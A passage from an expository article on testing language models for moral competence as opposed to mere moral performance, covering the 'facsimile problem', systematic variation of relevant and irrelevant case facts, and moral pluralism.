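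Philosophers dispute how much the thought experiment proves. Some accept the surprising conclusion that the two communities do not disagree. Others hold that the communities can disagree even if their words differ in meaning, for example because they favour incompatible courses of action. Elliott and Isserow argue that such disagreements create no special problem for analytic naturalism, the view that analysing moral words would show that they stand for natural properties. If real disagreement does not require a shared meaning, then a real conflict between two models' advice does not prove that they share a concept.

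### Moral performance and moral competence

None of these theories specifies what a developer should test. Julia Haas and colleagues from Google DeepMind and several universities make practical proposals in a February 2026 paper in *Nature*. UAB Reporter (2026), the University of Alabama at Birmingham's news site, describes the proposals with comments from Joshua May, a philosopher there and a co-author. The paper distinguishes moral performance, which is producing morally appropriate outputs, from moral competence, which is producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations.

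This standard is stricter than some others in the field. Kilov and colleagues define moral competence as the ability to act in accordance with moral principles, which a model might do for irrelevant reasons. Held-out accuracy measures performance, and a model can perform well by reproducing familiar answers. Haas and colleagues call the difficulty of telling such imitation from competence the "facsimile problem". The problem is acute for current models because their training data include most published moral dilemmas and the commentary on them.

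Their first remedy is to write new cases that invite the wrong association. In one example, artificial insemination leaves a family with very unusual biological relationships. A model that has only learned to link unusual family relationships with incest might condemn the arrangement, even though the usual objections to incest may not apply. Researchers should also present each case in different wordings and formats, because some models have given opposite answers to the same question when asked for a brief open-ended reply instead of a multiple-choice answer.

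Their second proposal is to vary the facts of a case systematically, changing some that matter morally and others that do not. Deceiving one's spouse is usually wrong but may be fine before a surprise party, while the day of the week makes no difference. If *r* stands for the relevant facts and *i* and *i*′ for two sets of irrelevant ones, a competent model's verdict *f* should satisfy

*f*(*r*, *i*) = *f*(*r*, *i*′)

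and should change with *r* where the change matters. With three relevant facts and four irrelevant ones, each either present or absent, a single story has 128 versions. They fall into eight groups of 16, and within each group every verdict should be the same.

A model that passed such a test on unfamiliar stories would be neither repeating memorized answers nor reacting to the irrelevant details that the researchers varied. That would be strong evidence that it has a settled concept in the area. Its responses to the relevant facts would also help researchers distinguish a slip from a different rule.

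The result would depend on which facts the researchers thought to vary. If they vary consent, the harm rule fails, because it gives the same verdict on an operation whether or not the patient agreed to it. But if every story in the test involves an unwilling victim, both the harm rule and the consent rule pass. Underspecification can therefore recur in the competence test, though many cruder rules would have failed it.

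Few studies come close to this standard. Of the 69 papers Snoswell and colleagues surveyed, 66 used a fixed set of cases, which later models may have seen in training. A third of the papers tested, often only indirectly, whether models could tell which facts of a case mattered, and three tested whether a model could recognise that it needed more information. May does not believe that current systems have moral competence, though he thinks future ones might. Few researchers have looked for moral competence, so we can infer little about the best current models from the lack of evidence so far.

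Haas and colleagues add that no clever test will remove the problem of moral pluralism, because norms vary across cultures and areas of life. They suggest that the world may need an international effort to develop evaluations for particular cultures. Even within one culture, two models could respond to all the relevant facts about the son and his dying mother and still give opposite verdicts, because one gives more weight to her comfort and the other to her wish to know. Two competent people might differ in the same way. The tests could therefore show that both models judge the lie for relevant reasons without showing which verdict is correct.
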